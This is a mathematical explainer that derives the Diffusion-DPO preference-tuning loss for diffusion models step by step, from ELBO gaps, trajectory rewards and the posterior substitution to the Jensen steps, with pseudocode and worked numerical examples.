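# The likelihood approximations behind Diffusion-DPO and whether they are sound

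## Diffusion models, their likelihoods and direct preference optimization

Diffusion-DPO, first posted by Wallace and colleagues in 2023, fine-tunes text-to-image models on human preferences. It trains on pairs of images made for the same prompt, with the image a person preferred labelled the winner and the other the loser. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied the method to their large base models.

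Diffusion-DPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO uses the probability that a model assigns to an output. This can be computed exactly for a language model but not for a diffusion image generator, so Diffusion-DPO uses differences of denoising errors instead. Judging this substitution requires knowing how a diffusion model defines a likelihood and what DPO does with it.

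### Adding noise and removing it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out the standard formulation in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). The forward process, written $q$, takes a clean image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ timesteps, shrinking the image slightly each time:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1},\ (1-\alpha_t) I\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(x; m, S)$ is the Gaussian density with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, and each $\alpha_t$ is a constant just below 1. The forward process has no trainable parts. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and let the noise variance $1-\alpha_t$ rise linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. (In latent diffusion models, $x_0$ is a compressed encoding of the image instead of its pixels. The mathematics is the same, but the likelihood is then that of the encoding.)

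Adding Gaussian noise many times amounts to adding it once with a larger variance, so the noisy image at any timestep has a closed form:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_t$$

Training can jump to any noise level with a single random draw. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the coefficient on the original image is about 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1000, where the noised image is almost entirely noise.

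The reverse process runs in the other direction, and it is the part that training shapes. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and takes $T$ Gaussian steps towards a clean image:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t), \qquad p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and the full sequence $x_{0:T}$, from pure noise to clean image, is called a trajectory. Every step also depends on the prompt, which these formulas leave out for now. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that many steps are needed because the distribution over cleaner images is nearly Gaussian when a step removes only a little noise. When a step removes a lot of noise, several quite different cleaner images may be plausible, and a single Gaussian cannot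 represent them.

The network does not output the mean $\mu_\theta$ directly. It takes the noisy image and the timestep and outputs a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ at the noise, from which the mean follows:

$$\mu_\theta(x_t, t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right)$$

The denoising error is the squared distance $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$ between the true noise and the network's guess. Training usually draws an image, a timestep and some noise, mixes them by the closed form above, and adjusts the network to lower this error. The error does not go to zero even for a perfect network, because many combinations of image and noise give the same $x_t$. Lai and colleagues show that the best possible guess is the average of the noise over all those combinations.

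### A likelihood spread over every trajectory

The reverse process can reach the same image by many trajectories. The probability density that the model gives to an image is the total over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T})\, dx_{1:T}$$

Each noisy version contains as many numbers as the image, so with 1,000 timesteps and a 256 by 256 colour image, the integral is over roughly 197 million dimensions.

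This obstacle arises because a preference dataset contains only finished images, so computing their likelihoods requires integrating over the unobserved trajectories behind them. The density of one complete trajectory requires no integral, since it is a product of Gaussian factors that a computer can evaluate. Descriptions of the obstacle sometimes blur this distinction. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), for example, states that the likelihood ratios of trajectories would require integrating over all the intermediate noise steps. One could try to estimate the integral by running the reverse process many times and averaging the density that the last step gives to the image in question, but practically every run would end at some other image and contribute nothing.

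Sampling from a diffusion model can also be done by solving an ordinary differential equation. A change-of-variables formula then gives the likelihood from the divergence of the equation's drift along the path. Lai and colleagues describe this computation as intensive and say that gradients passed back through a whole sampling path can vanish or explode. So when papers call the likelihood "intractable", they mean that it takes too much computation to evaluate at every training step, although researchers do sometimes compute it for evaluation.

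### The evidence lower bound and its gap

During training, it is practical to compute only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The derivation uses Jensen's inequality. For a concave function such as the logarithm, the average of the function's values is never more than the function's value at the average. For example, the base-10 logarithms of 1 and 100 average 1, while the logarithm of their average, 50.5, is about 1.7. The inequality is reversed for convex functions, and Diffusion-DPO uses that form too.

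To apply it, multiply and divide inside the integral by the forward process, which turns the integral into an average over noisy versions drawn from $q$:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right] = \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0)$$

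The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It requires only samples from the forward process, which are cheap, and Gaussian densities.

How much does the inequality give away? The answer is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lu (2026) defines it as

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right] \geq 0$$

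with equality only when the two distributions are the same. Now split the model's joint density into the density of the image and the density of the rest of the trajectory given that image, $p_\theta(x_{0:T}) = p_\theta(x_0)\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$. The second factor is the model's posterior over trajectories: of all the ways in which this model could have produced this image, how probable each one is. Putting the product into the ELBO gives an exact identity:

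$$\log p_\theta(x_0) = \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)$$

The KL term is the ELBO gap. It is zero for an image exactly when the forward process and the model's posterior assign the same probabilities to every noisy sequence leading to that image. For this to hold for all images, the reverse process must be the exact time reversal of the forward process applied to the model's own images, which need not resemble the training data. With a finite number of Gaussian steps, the reverse process cannot match this reversal exactly for images as complicated as photographs, but it can come close if the steps are small.

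In a toy case with a single number in place of an image, let $T=1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.5$, and let the model draw $x_1$ from a standard Gaussian and then $x_0$ from a Gaussian with mean $a x_1$ and variance 0.5. At $a = \sqrt{0.5}$, the model's posterior equals $q$ for every $x_0$, so the gap is zero. At $a = 0$, $x_1$ has no influence on $x_0$, and the gap is about $0.10 + 0.25\,x_0^2$, which is 0.1 at $x_0 = 0$ and 1.1 at $x_0 = 2$. The gap therefore depends on both the data point and the parameters. An ELBO can fall because the likelihood has fallen or because the gap has widened, and we cannot tell which from the ELBO alone.

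In a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model trained on the same bound, a second network learns $q$, which can help narrow the gap. In a diffusion model $q$ is fixed, so training can narrow the gap only by changing the reverse process.

The link from the ELBO to denoising errors comes from regrouping its terms, as Ho and colleagues do:

$$-\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_T\mid x_0)\,\|\,p(x_T)\big) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{E}_q[\mathrm{KL}_t] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_\theta(x_0\mid x_1)\big]$$

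Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the KL divergence from the forward process's distribution over $x_{t-1}$, given $x_t$ and the clean image, to the model's denoising step from $x_t$. The leading term has no trainable parameters, and *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) notes that it is close to zero if the noising destroys the data well enough. Ho and colleagues measured it at about 0.00001 bits per dimension. Each term in the sum compares two Gaussians, because the forward process becomes Gaussian in reverse once one conditions on the clean image. With fixed variances, such a comparison reduces to the squared distance between two means, and the noise-prediction formula turns that distance into a denoising error. Treating the final term as Gaussian too, one gets

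$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) = C - \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

where $C$ does not depend on the network and $w_t$ is the timestep weight, which everyday training usually drops. Lower weighted denoising error means a higher ELBO. It does not have to mean a higher likelihood by the same amount. Ho and colleagues were careful about the difference: for their model with the best samples on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they gave the negative log-likelihood as "at most" 3.75 bits per dimension, because the bound was what they had computed.

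### From preferences to the DPO loss

DPO starts from a model of how people choose. Suppose that each output $x$ for a prompt $c$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(c,x)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers $x^w$ to $x^l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

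If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one output's reward is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then train the generator to earn high reward without straying far from where it began:

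$$\max_{p_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the frozen copy from before preference training, and beta sets how strongly the objective holds the trained model to it. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that they could skip the reward model, because this problem has a closed-form solution:

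$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

This follows from substituting the definition of $p^*$ into the objective, which gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*) + \beta\log Z(c)$. The last term does not depend on $p_\theta$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $p_\theta = p^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model reweighted towards high reward.

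The normalizer $Z(c)$ is a total over every possible output, so this formula is useless for computing $p^*$ directly. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

The term with $Z(c)$ is the same for both outputs in a pair. In the Bradley–Terry formula it cancels. Replacing $p^*$ by the model under training, and maximizing the probability of the recorded choices, gives the DPO loss:

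$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(c,x^w,x^l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right)\right]$$

The difference inside the inner brackets, called the margin, is how much more the winner's log-likelihood has risen relative to the reference model than the loser's has. At the start of training the trained and reference models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss depends only on the margin and falls as the margin grows, so both log-likelihoods may drop as long as the loser's drops further.

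Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables loses no generality. If the reference model gives every output positive probability, any reward function can be written as a log-likelihood ratio between some model and the reference, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The gradient of their loss raises the winner's log-likelihood and lowers the loser's, with a weight $\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin})$ that is large for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. Without this weight, their language models could degenerate. When the likelihoods are approximated, an error in the margin therefore affects the size of each pair's gradient as well as its direction.

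None of this algebra refers to text. It holds for any model with a probability distribution over its outputs, diffusion models included, and the trouble starts only when someone tries to evaluate the loss. A conventional language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its probability for a whole response $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is a product of the probabilities it computes anyway:

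$$\log p_\theta(x\mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

One pass of the network over the finished response gives every term in that sum, with no hidden trajectory to integrate over. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) draws the same contrast and gives it as the reason for using approximations based on denoising performance. Diffusion models that generate text have the same difficulty as those that generate images. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which presents a family of diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters, replaces the log-likelihoods in the DPO loss with ELBOs.

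For each preference pair, the loss uses the log-likelihoods of the winner and the loser under both the model being trained and the reference model, but a diffusion model does not provide any of these four values.

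## Deriving the Diffusion-DPO loss step by step

Diffusion-DPO replaces those four missing log-likelihoods with four denoising errors in six steps. Three steps are exact, two are inequalities and one is an approximation. The supplement to *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) goes through all six. Other papers restate parts of the derivation, sometimes in a different order, and the order affects what one can conclude about the result.

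### Moving rewards and penalties to trajectories (inequality)

The density of an image is out of reach during training, but the density of a complete trajectory is easy to compute. Diffusion-DPO therefore restates the preference problem in terms of trajectories. Each trajectory gets a reward $R(c, x_{0:T})$, and the reward of an image is the average over the trajectories by which the model might have produced it:

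$$r(c, x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,\, c)}\big[R(c, x_{0:T})\big]$$

Lai and colleagues note that $R$ may depend on the final image alone or also on the steps leading to it. The people who label preference pairs see only finished images, so the data provide no basis for preferring one trajectory over another that ends at the same image.

The penalty for leaving the reference model needs the same treatment. In the original objective it is a KL divergence between two distributions over images, which again requires image densities. Diffusion-DPO uses the KL divergence between distributions over trajectories instead. The two are related by

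$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_0)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big]$$

with the prompt left out for brevity. The last term is never negative, so the trajectory penalty is at least as large as the image penalty. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (the method is called DMPO), describe the step in this way, as replacing the KL term by an upper bound. Two models might produce exactly the same images by different routes. The image penalty between them would be zero and the trajectory penalty would not.

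Since the objective subtracts the penalty, the new objective is never higher than the old one. How much does this cost? Possibly nothing at the optimum. The best distribution over trajectories has the same form as in ordinary DPO:

$$p^*(x_{0:T}\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(c,x_{0:T})}{\beta}\right)$$

If $R$ depends only on the final image, this formula multiplies the probability of every trajectory ending at that image by the same factor. The posterior over trajectories given the image therefore matches the reference model's, the extra KL term vanishes, and the distribution over images is the one that maximizes the original objective. A reverse process with Gaussian steps can only approximate $p^*$, and the model differs from $p^*$ during training, so the extra term is generally positive in practice.

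### The logistic loss over trajectories (exact)

From here the algebra follows that of DPO, with trajectories in place of images. Solving the last formula for $R$ and averaging over the posterior gives the reward of an image, and $Z(c)$ again cancels between winner and loser. With the model under training in place of $p^*$, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{traj}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x^w_{1:T}\mid x^w_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x^l_{1:T}\mid x^l_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\right]\right)\right)$$

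The averages are inside the sigmoid because Bradley–Terry compares the rewards of two images, and each of those rewards is itself an average.

This step is exact for the trajectory problem. It does not bring back the DPO margin, though. Splitting each joint density into an image density and a posterior shows what the winner's average contains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right] = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)$$

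The first term on the right is the quantity DPO requires. The second measures how much training has changed the model's distribution over denoising paths that end at this image. It is zero at the start of training, and later it can be larger for either the winner or the loser.

The earlier toy model, which has a single number in place of an image and a reverse step with mean $a x_1$, shows that the trajectory loss and the DPO loss are different functions of the model. Suppose the reference model has $a = \sqrt{0.5}$, the trained model has $a = 0$, the winner is the number 0 and the loser is the number 2. The reference model then draws its outputs from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the trained model from one with variance 0.5, which makes the loser much less likely under the trained model. The true margin is 2. The average trajectory log-ratio is 0.5 for both the winner and the loser, so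 the trajectory margin is 0. This is an extreme case, chosen for easy arithmetic.

Even the trajectory loss is impractical to train on, for three reasons that Lai and colleagues list. First, the averages run over trajectories that end at a given image, but a diffusion sampler starts from noise and may end at a different one. Second, the parameters $\theta$ appear in both the quantity being averaged and the sampling distribution, so the gradient has to pass through the sampling and becomes very noisy. Third, each trajectory has hundreds or thousands of steps, which must be evaluated for two images and two models. Splitting the trajectory by timestep addresses the length, and the posterior substitution addresses the sampling.

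### One term per timestep (exact)

The density of a trajectory is the density of its starting noise times the densities of its $T$ steps. Both models start from the same standard Gaussian, so the starting factors cancel in the ratio, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inversion-DPO*. What is left is a sum over timesteps:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} = T\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{U}\{1,\dots,T\}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\right]$$

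Here $\mathcal{U}\{1,\dots,T\}$ is the uniform distribution over timesteps. Writing the sum as $T$ times an average doesn't change its value, but it lets us estimate the sum from a single random timestep. With 1,000 timesteps, computing the whole sum for one preference pair would take 4,000 network evaluations. The factor $T$ stays in the formula from here on and is one reason the multipliers in published Diffusion-DPO losses are so large.

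Each term involves only two neighbouring noisy images, so it is also enough to sample $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ for the chosen timestep instead of a whole trajectory.

### The posterior substitution (approximation)

Those two noisy images should come from the model's own posterior, $p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0, c)$. Diffusion-DPO takes them from the forward process $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$. The loss for one pair becomes

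$$\mathcal{L}_{q} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta T\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\right]\right)$$

Using $q$ removes both sampling problems. Producing $x_t$ takes one draw of noise, and since $q$ has no trainable parameters, the gradient no longer has to pass through the sampling. But unlike the true posterior, $q$ doesn't depend on the prompt or on anything the model has learned.

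Critics of Diffusion-DPO have mostly focused on this step. Li, Liu and colleagues write that it introduces large estimation errors, and Kim and colleagues object that images noised by the forward process do not follow the path the model would take when denoising. Both teams propose replacements. Their objections seem reasonable, but knowing that $q$ differs from the posterior is not enough to determine how wrong the loss is. We also need to work out what the substituted quantity is.

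It turns out to be something familiar. The ELBO is the average of $\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}) - \log q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ over trajectories drawn from $q$. The average of $-\log q$ is the entropy of the forward process, a measure of its randomness. It is the same number for the trained model and for the reference model, because both use the same $q$. Subtracting one ELBO from the other therefore removes it:

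$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right]$$

The right-hand side is exactly the winner's or the loser's part of $\mathcal{L}_q$. So after the substitution, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{q} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x^w_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_0)\big] - \big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x^l_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_0)\big]\big)\Big)$$

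This is the DPO loss with an ELBO in place of each log-likelihood. One could have written it down at the start and skipped the trajectory rewards. *LLaDA2.0* does this for text, citing established practice with diffusion models, and sets beta to 0.1.

The ELBO form also gives the error exactly, because each log-likelihood is its ELBO plus the ELBO gap. Write $G_\theta(x_0)$ for the gap of the trained model and $G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)$ for that of the reference model. Then

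$$\text{surrogate margin} = \text{margin} - \big[G_\theta(x^w_0) - G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_0)\big] + \big[G_\theta(x^l_0) - G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_0)\big]$$

A large ELBO gap causes no error if fine-tuning doesn't change it, because it cancels against the reference model's gap. A change in the gap also cancels if it is equal for the winner and loser. The error comes only from changes that differ between the two images. It is zero at the start of training, but the derivation doesn't bound its size or determine its sign.

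In the toy model, only the trained model has a gap, which is about 0.1 at the winner and 1.1 at the loser. The surrogate margin is therefore $2 - 0.1 + 1.1 = 3$. The true margin is 2 and the trajectory margin is 0, so the substitution here replaces an underestimate with an overestimate.

### The Jensen step (inequality)

The loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ still has an average inside the sigmoid. To limit computation, each training step samples only one timestep and one draw of noise per image, which gives an unbiased estimate of the margin. Because $-\log\sigma$ is nonlinear, applying it to that estimate gives a biased estimate of the loss. Diffusion-DPO avoids this problem by changing the loss so that the average is outside $-\log\sigma$.

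Let $D_t$ be the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-ratio at timestep $t$, for particular noisy images $x^w_t$ and $x^l_t$, averaged over the slightly cleaner images $x^w_{t-1}$ and $x^l_{t-1}$. Since $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}[D_t]\big)\ \leq\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta T D_t)\big]$$

The loss from a single random draw is an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. If there are only two equally likely draws, with margins $\beta T D_t$ of 4 and −2, the average margin is 1 and the loss on the left is 0.31. On the right, the losses are 0.02 and 2.13, which average 1.07. The gap between the two sides tends to be larger when the margins vary more between draws.

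The step also changes the gradient. On the left, every timestep contributes with the same factor, $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, which reflects how well the model ranks the pair overall. On the right, the draw with margin 4 has a factor of 0.02 and the draw with margin −2 has a factor of 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on timesteps where the model's denoising favours the loser, even for pairs the model ranks correctly overall.

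The average over $x_{t-1}$ stays inside because it has a closed form, although Jensen's inequality would allow moving it out as well.

### From log-ratios to four denoising errors (exact)

Write $q_t$ for the forward process's distribution over $x_{t-1}$ once the clean image and $x_t$ are known, and $p_{\theta,t}$ for the trained model's denoising step from $x_t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log p_{\theta,t}] = -\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_{\theta,t}) + \mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log q_t]$$

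and the same holds for the reference model. The last term is again common to both and cancels. Four KL divergences remain, one for each combination of image and model:

$$D_t = -\big(\mathrm{KL}^w_\theta - \mathrm{KL}^w_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \big(\mathrm{KL}^l_\theta - \mathrm{KL}^l_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

At $t = 1$ the forward distribution is a point mass at the clean image, so the KL divergence is infinite. But the difference of log-densities is finite and follows the same final formula.

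Both distributions in each KL divergence are Gaussian. When the trained and reference models use the same fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, subtracting one model's divergence from the other's cancels everything except the squared distances between means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the forward distribution has this variance, but the result does not require it.

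The forward distribution's mean has the same form as the model's, with the true noise where the model has its guess:

$$\tilde\mu_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon\right)$$

In the difference $\tilde\mu_t - \mu_\theta$, the noisy image drops out and only the error in the noise prediction is left. Each squared distance is thus a denoising error times a known factor, and dividing by $2\sigma_t^2$ gives the timestep weight:

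$$w_t = \frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Write $e^w_\theta = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t, t, c)\|^2$ for the trained model's denoising error on the winner, and similarly for the loser and the reference model. The final loss, averaged over the dataset, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Diffusion\text{-}DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(c,x^w_0,x^l_0),\ t,\ \epsilon^w,\ \epsilon^l}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T w_t\big(\big[e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] - \big[e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

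The loss falls when the trained model denoises the winner better, relative to the reference model, than it denoises the loser. Beta has a minus sign in front of it because a lower error corresponds to a higher likelihood.

Papers seldom print all three factors $\beta$, $T$ and $w_t$. The DMPO paper by Li and colleagues merges $T$ and the weight into $\beta$, and Kim and colleagues print only a $\beta$ in their final loss. Such a $\beta$ is a combined scale, so the 2,000 that Kim and colleagues used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a loss of the same shape is not comparable with the 0.1 in *LLaDA2.0*. Using one constant at every noise level also departs from the derivation, which prescribes a different weight for each timestep.

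### Why the order of the steps matters

Kim et al. and the *Linear-DPO* paper make the posterior substitution first and then apply Jensen's inequality. The DMPO paper applies Jensen's inequality first when deriving its own objective, which puts the same margin into a different function. The final formulas don't show which step came first, because the four denoising errors are the same in either order.

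If we first replace the log-likelihoods in the DPO loss with ELBOs, the final loss (with the derived weights) is an upper bound on the resulting loss. Whether it is also an upper bound on the original DPO loss depends on the ELBO gaps.

Applying Jensen's inequality first gives an upper bound on the trajectory loss that still contains the model's posterior. Replacing the posterior with $q$ then changes the value of that bound by an unknown amount, up or down, so no inequality connects the final loss to anything before the replacement. The ELBOs also never appear as a recognizable unit. DMPO's version moves the average over both $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ outside the function, then writes the result with KL divergences, which already contain an average over $x_{t-1}$. This moves that average back inside, which for a convex function can lower the value but not raise it. Leaving $x_{t-1}$ inside from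 the beginning avoids both moves.

Lai and colleagues also start with Jensen's inequality, which they apply once to the trajectories and once to the timesteps. They never mention the posterior substitution. Their formulas average over the model's posterior until the last stage, where they instead make the noisy images by adding fresh noise to clean ones. Their last formula, which they call a practical surrogate, also leaves out the log-sigmoid and minimizes the weighted difference of errors. This is a different loss, because without the sigmoid a pair's weight in the gradient doesn't shrink as its margin grows.

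(Anyone checking the algebra against *Linear-DPO* should know that one intermediate line has the wrong signs on the reference model's two KL terms. The squared-error formula after it has the signs right.)

### The training loop

In pseudocode, training with a single combined scale looks like this:

```
reference = frozen copy of model

repeat:
    pick a prompt c with its winner x_w and loser x_l
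    pick a timestep t uniformly from 1 to T
    draw Gaussian noise eps

    noisy_w = sqrt(abar[t]) * x_w + sqrt(1 - abar[t]) * eps
    noisy_l = sqrt(abar[t]) * x_l + sqrt(1 - abar[t]) * eps

    # four network evaluations
    e_w     = error(eps, model(noisy_w, t, c))
    e_l     = error(eps, model(noisy_l, t, c))
    e_w_ref = error(eps, reference(noisy_w, t, c))    # no gradient
    e_l_ref = error(eps, reference(noisy_l, t, c))    # no gradient

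    margin = -scale * ((e_w - e_w_ref) - (e_l - e_l_ref))
    loss   = -log(sigmoid(margin))

    take a gradient step on loss, changing only model
```

Ordinary diffusion training needs one network evaluation per image. Here there are two per image, and only the trained model's evaluations need gradients.

The trained and reference models receive identical noisy images, which greatly improves the estimate. Denoising errors vary widely with the timestep and the noise, but two models with nearly the same parameters share most of that variation, so subtracting their errors removes it.

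The pseudocode in the DMPO paper also uses the same noise for winner and loser, as above, while the derivations in Kim and colleagues and *Linear-DPO* use separate $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$. Either choice is legitimate, because the margin inside $\mathcal{L}_q$ is a difference of two averages, which stays the same whether or not the two draws are related. Lai and colleagues give variance reduction as the reason for sharing. If sharing makes the difference less variable, it also makes the Jensen step increase the loss by less, since that increase comes from the same variation.

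### One update in numbers

Suppose that the errors are averages over all the numbers in the image encoding. (With sums, as in DMPO's pseudocode, the scale would have to be much smaller to give the same margins.) For some pair, timestep and noise, the four evaluations come out as follows:

| | Trained model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.100 | 0.102 | −0.002 |
| Loser | 0.110 | 0.109 | +0.001 |

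The trained model denoises the winner about 2% better than the reference model does and the loser about 1% worse. Subtracting the loser's change in error from the winner's gives −0.003. With a combined scale of 1,000, the surrogate margin is 3, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(3) \approx 0.049$.

For the gradient, Li and colleagues, in *Linear-DPO*, give a formula that, for one draw and with $s$ for the combined scale, reads

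$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = s\;\sigma(-\text{margin})\;\nabla_\theta\big(e^w_\theta - e^l_\theta\big)$$

They interpret it as weighted fine-tuning that combines gradient descent on the winner's denoising error with gradient ascent on the loser's. In the example, the factor $\sigma(-3)$ is about 0.047, down from 0.5 at the start of training. If the gradients of the errors are similar in size to what they were then, this draw now moves the model about a tenth as much.

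The reference model's errors enter the gradient only through the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so for a given draw the reference model affects the size of the update but not its direction. No term in this gradient pulls the model's predictions back towards those of the reference model, even when the model has drifted a long way.

The factor depends strongly on small differences in error:

| Case | Margin | Loss | Factor | Factor × scale |
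|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, scale 1,000 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 500 |
| The example, scale 1,000 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 47 |
| Same size of difference, favouring the loser | −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 | 953 |
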